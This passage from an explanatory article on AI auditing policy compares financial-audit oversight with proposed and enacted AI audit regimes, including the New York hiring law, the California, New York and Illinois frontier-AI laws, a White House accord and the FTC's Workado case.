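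Companies still pay their own auditors under this system, so it relies heavily on inspections, and inspectors continue to find problems. Of the audits that the board's staff inspected in 2023, 46% had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Still, more than twenty years after the reform, a signed audit report does not guarantee that the auditor did the work properly.

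AI evaluation has no equivalent of these inspectors, or of the accounting rules that define a correct set of accounts. Cotra argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that talk of "auditing" them therefore puts "the cart before the horse". She would like third parties to play that role eventually. Tech Policy Press' *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits Are Coming* raised the related worry that early audits could set well-intended but inappropriate precedents.

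### Should audits be compulsory?

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

That law requires an employer to have such a tool audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. But it applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Researchers checked 391 employers in the city and found published audits from 18. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is breaking it. The city agency that enforces the law reviewed 32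 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

An employer that does publish an audit can show it to a rejected applicant who complains of bias, even if the audit tested little of what matters to that applicant. The audit can then protect the company while doing nothing for the person it was meant to help.

The main argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary ones cover only the companies that agree to them, and a company can leave when the findings turn bad. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that an exit clause lets a developer keep adverse findings from the public, who may learn only that a review took place. A legal duty would also apply to rivals, so a careful company would not fall behind by taking time to be audited.

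A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes an economic case for the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. It argues that the bill would turn independent verification into a field of its own. Most of the expertise is now inside the companies. Insurers could begin to cover catastrophic risks from AI once they had assessments they could trust, and their prices would give developers a reason to fix the problems that assessors found. Such pricing depends on assessments that predict accidents, and nobody has yet shown that AI assessments do.

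Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in September, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a milder version, a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The power to expel would matter most, because a standards body without it could publish findings, as METR and others already do.

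New York's hiring law is a good argument against letting companies decide whether they need an audit, but a weak one against compulsory audits in general. Lawmakers can use something easy to measure, such as revenue, to determine which companies are covered, and they can staff the enforcing agency with people who know the subject. Interest is growing. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

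### What the new state laws require

Three American states have passed laws that require large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The framework describes how the developer will assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Not required |
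| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 |

If a company's framework promises a pause at a certain level of ability, an evaluator can test whether its model has reached that level. But companies write these frameworks themselves, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some of them lack clear thresholds. Without a clear threshold, an evaluator cannot show that a company should have paused.

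Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, goes further than the other two states. The auditor must be independent and have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This would probably exclude an auditor with as many business ties to a developer as Accenture has to Anthropic. The developer must also provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents it published with redactions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This gives the auditor a stronger right to information than most evaluators have under their current contracts, because the developer cannot simply refuse.

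The auditor then judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and identifies any material deviations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). This is mostly a check on whether the company did what it promised. An auditor could report full compliance even if the company's framework is weak or its tests were too poor to reveal a dangerous ability. Treating a clean audit as proof that a model is safe would repeat HireVue's mistake on a larger scale.

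Illinois also has to solve Cotra's problem within about a year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has yet agreed on any for the safety of AI models. The first auditors will in effect write them, with input from the developers who hire them.

The developer has to publish a "high-level summary" of the auditor's report within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Readers may learn from the summary that the auditor found a deviation but not get enough detail to judge how serious it was.

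The fines are small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and people harmed by a violation cannot sue under it. A public finding that a company broke the law might well cost it more than the fine, through lost customers and a lower share price.

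### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen to rely on companies' promises rather than on law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord that he called "morally binding". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company will set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. The arrangement resembles the one Sarbanes-Oxley imposed on public companies, but it has no inspectors or penalties.

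The accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. But on the same day, Trump promised that the government would not support "guardrails" on AI. He had opposed such limits before the accord, so it did not cause his position, but it gave him an answer to people who wanted more.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the six companies in the accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, the accord's first deadline. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract months before the auditor checks anything.

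### A duty to answer

A checker without the power to punish can still have influence if the organization it checks has to reply. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order changes. But when it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the law requires the department to state in writing within 90 days whether it will comply and, if it refuses, why. The board publishes the replies and tracks what happens next.

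*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes something similar for AI, in which developers publish how they plan to respond to findings and report their progress. Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and they also recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A duty to reply would be a small burden on developers, and researchers could then count actual refusals instead of guessing what silence means.

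Ordinary users and reporters would also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* says that most of them now email one company, post the flaw on social media before someone else does, or keep quiet because they don't know whom to tell. Software companies have had a better system for years, and Google paid outside researchers $12 million in one year for reporting flaws in its software. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal for a shared reporting system that would also track whether developers address each flaw. A journalist who used it would have a record of when the company learned of the problem, which would make a follow-up story much stronger.

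### When a false claim breaks the law

US consumer law forbids companies to mislead customers about what a product can do, including AI products. Workado, a small American company, advertised a tool as 98% accurate at recognising AI-written text. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. The FTC also alleged that the underlying model had been built only to classify academic writing, although Workado sold the tool for much wider use.

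Workado settled, and the FTC made its order final that August. The order bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detection tools without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. Workado also had to write to customers about the settlement and must report to the FTC on its compliance for several years. It paid no fine, but it could be fined for violating the order.

The Workado case was easier than many disputes over AI claims would be, because the company had advertised a specific number for a product that anyone could buy and test, and the independent result was far below it. OpenAI's claim that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath would be harder to challenge, because the company had mentioned the unusual settings and never sold the version it tested. A slogan such as "the AGI era" is probably too vague for a regulator to prove false.

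Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability appear mostly in safety documents, not advertisements, and the state laws may help with these. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. That exception would probably protect a developer that honestly relied on weak tests. The developer would have much more trouble claiming good faith if an evaluator had already warned it in writing that the tests were inadequate, so even a warning it ignored may matter in court.
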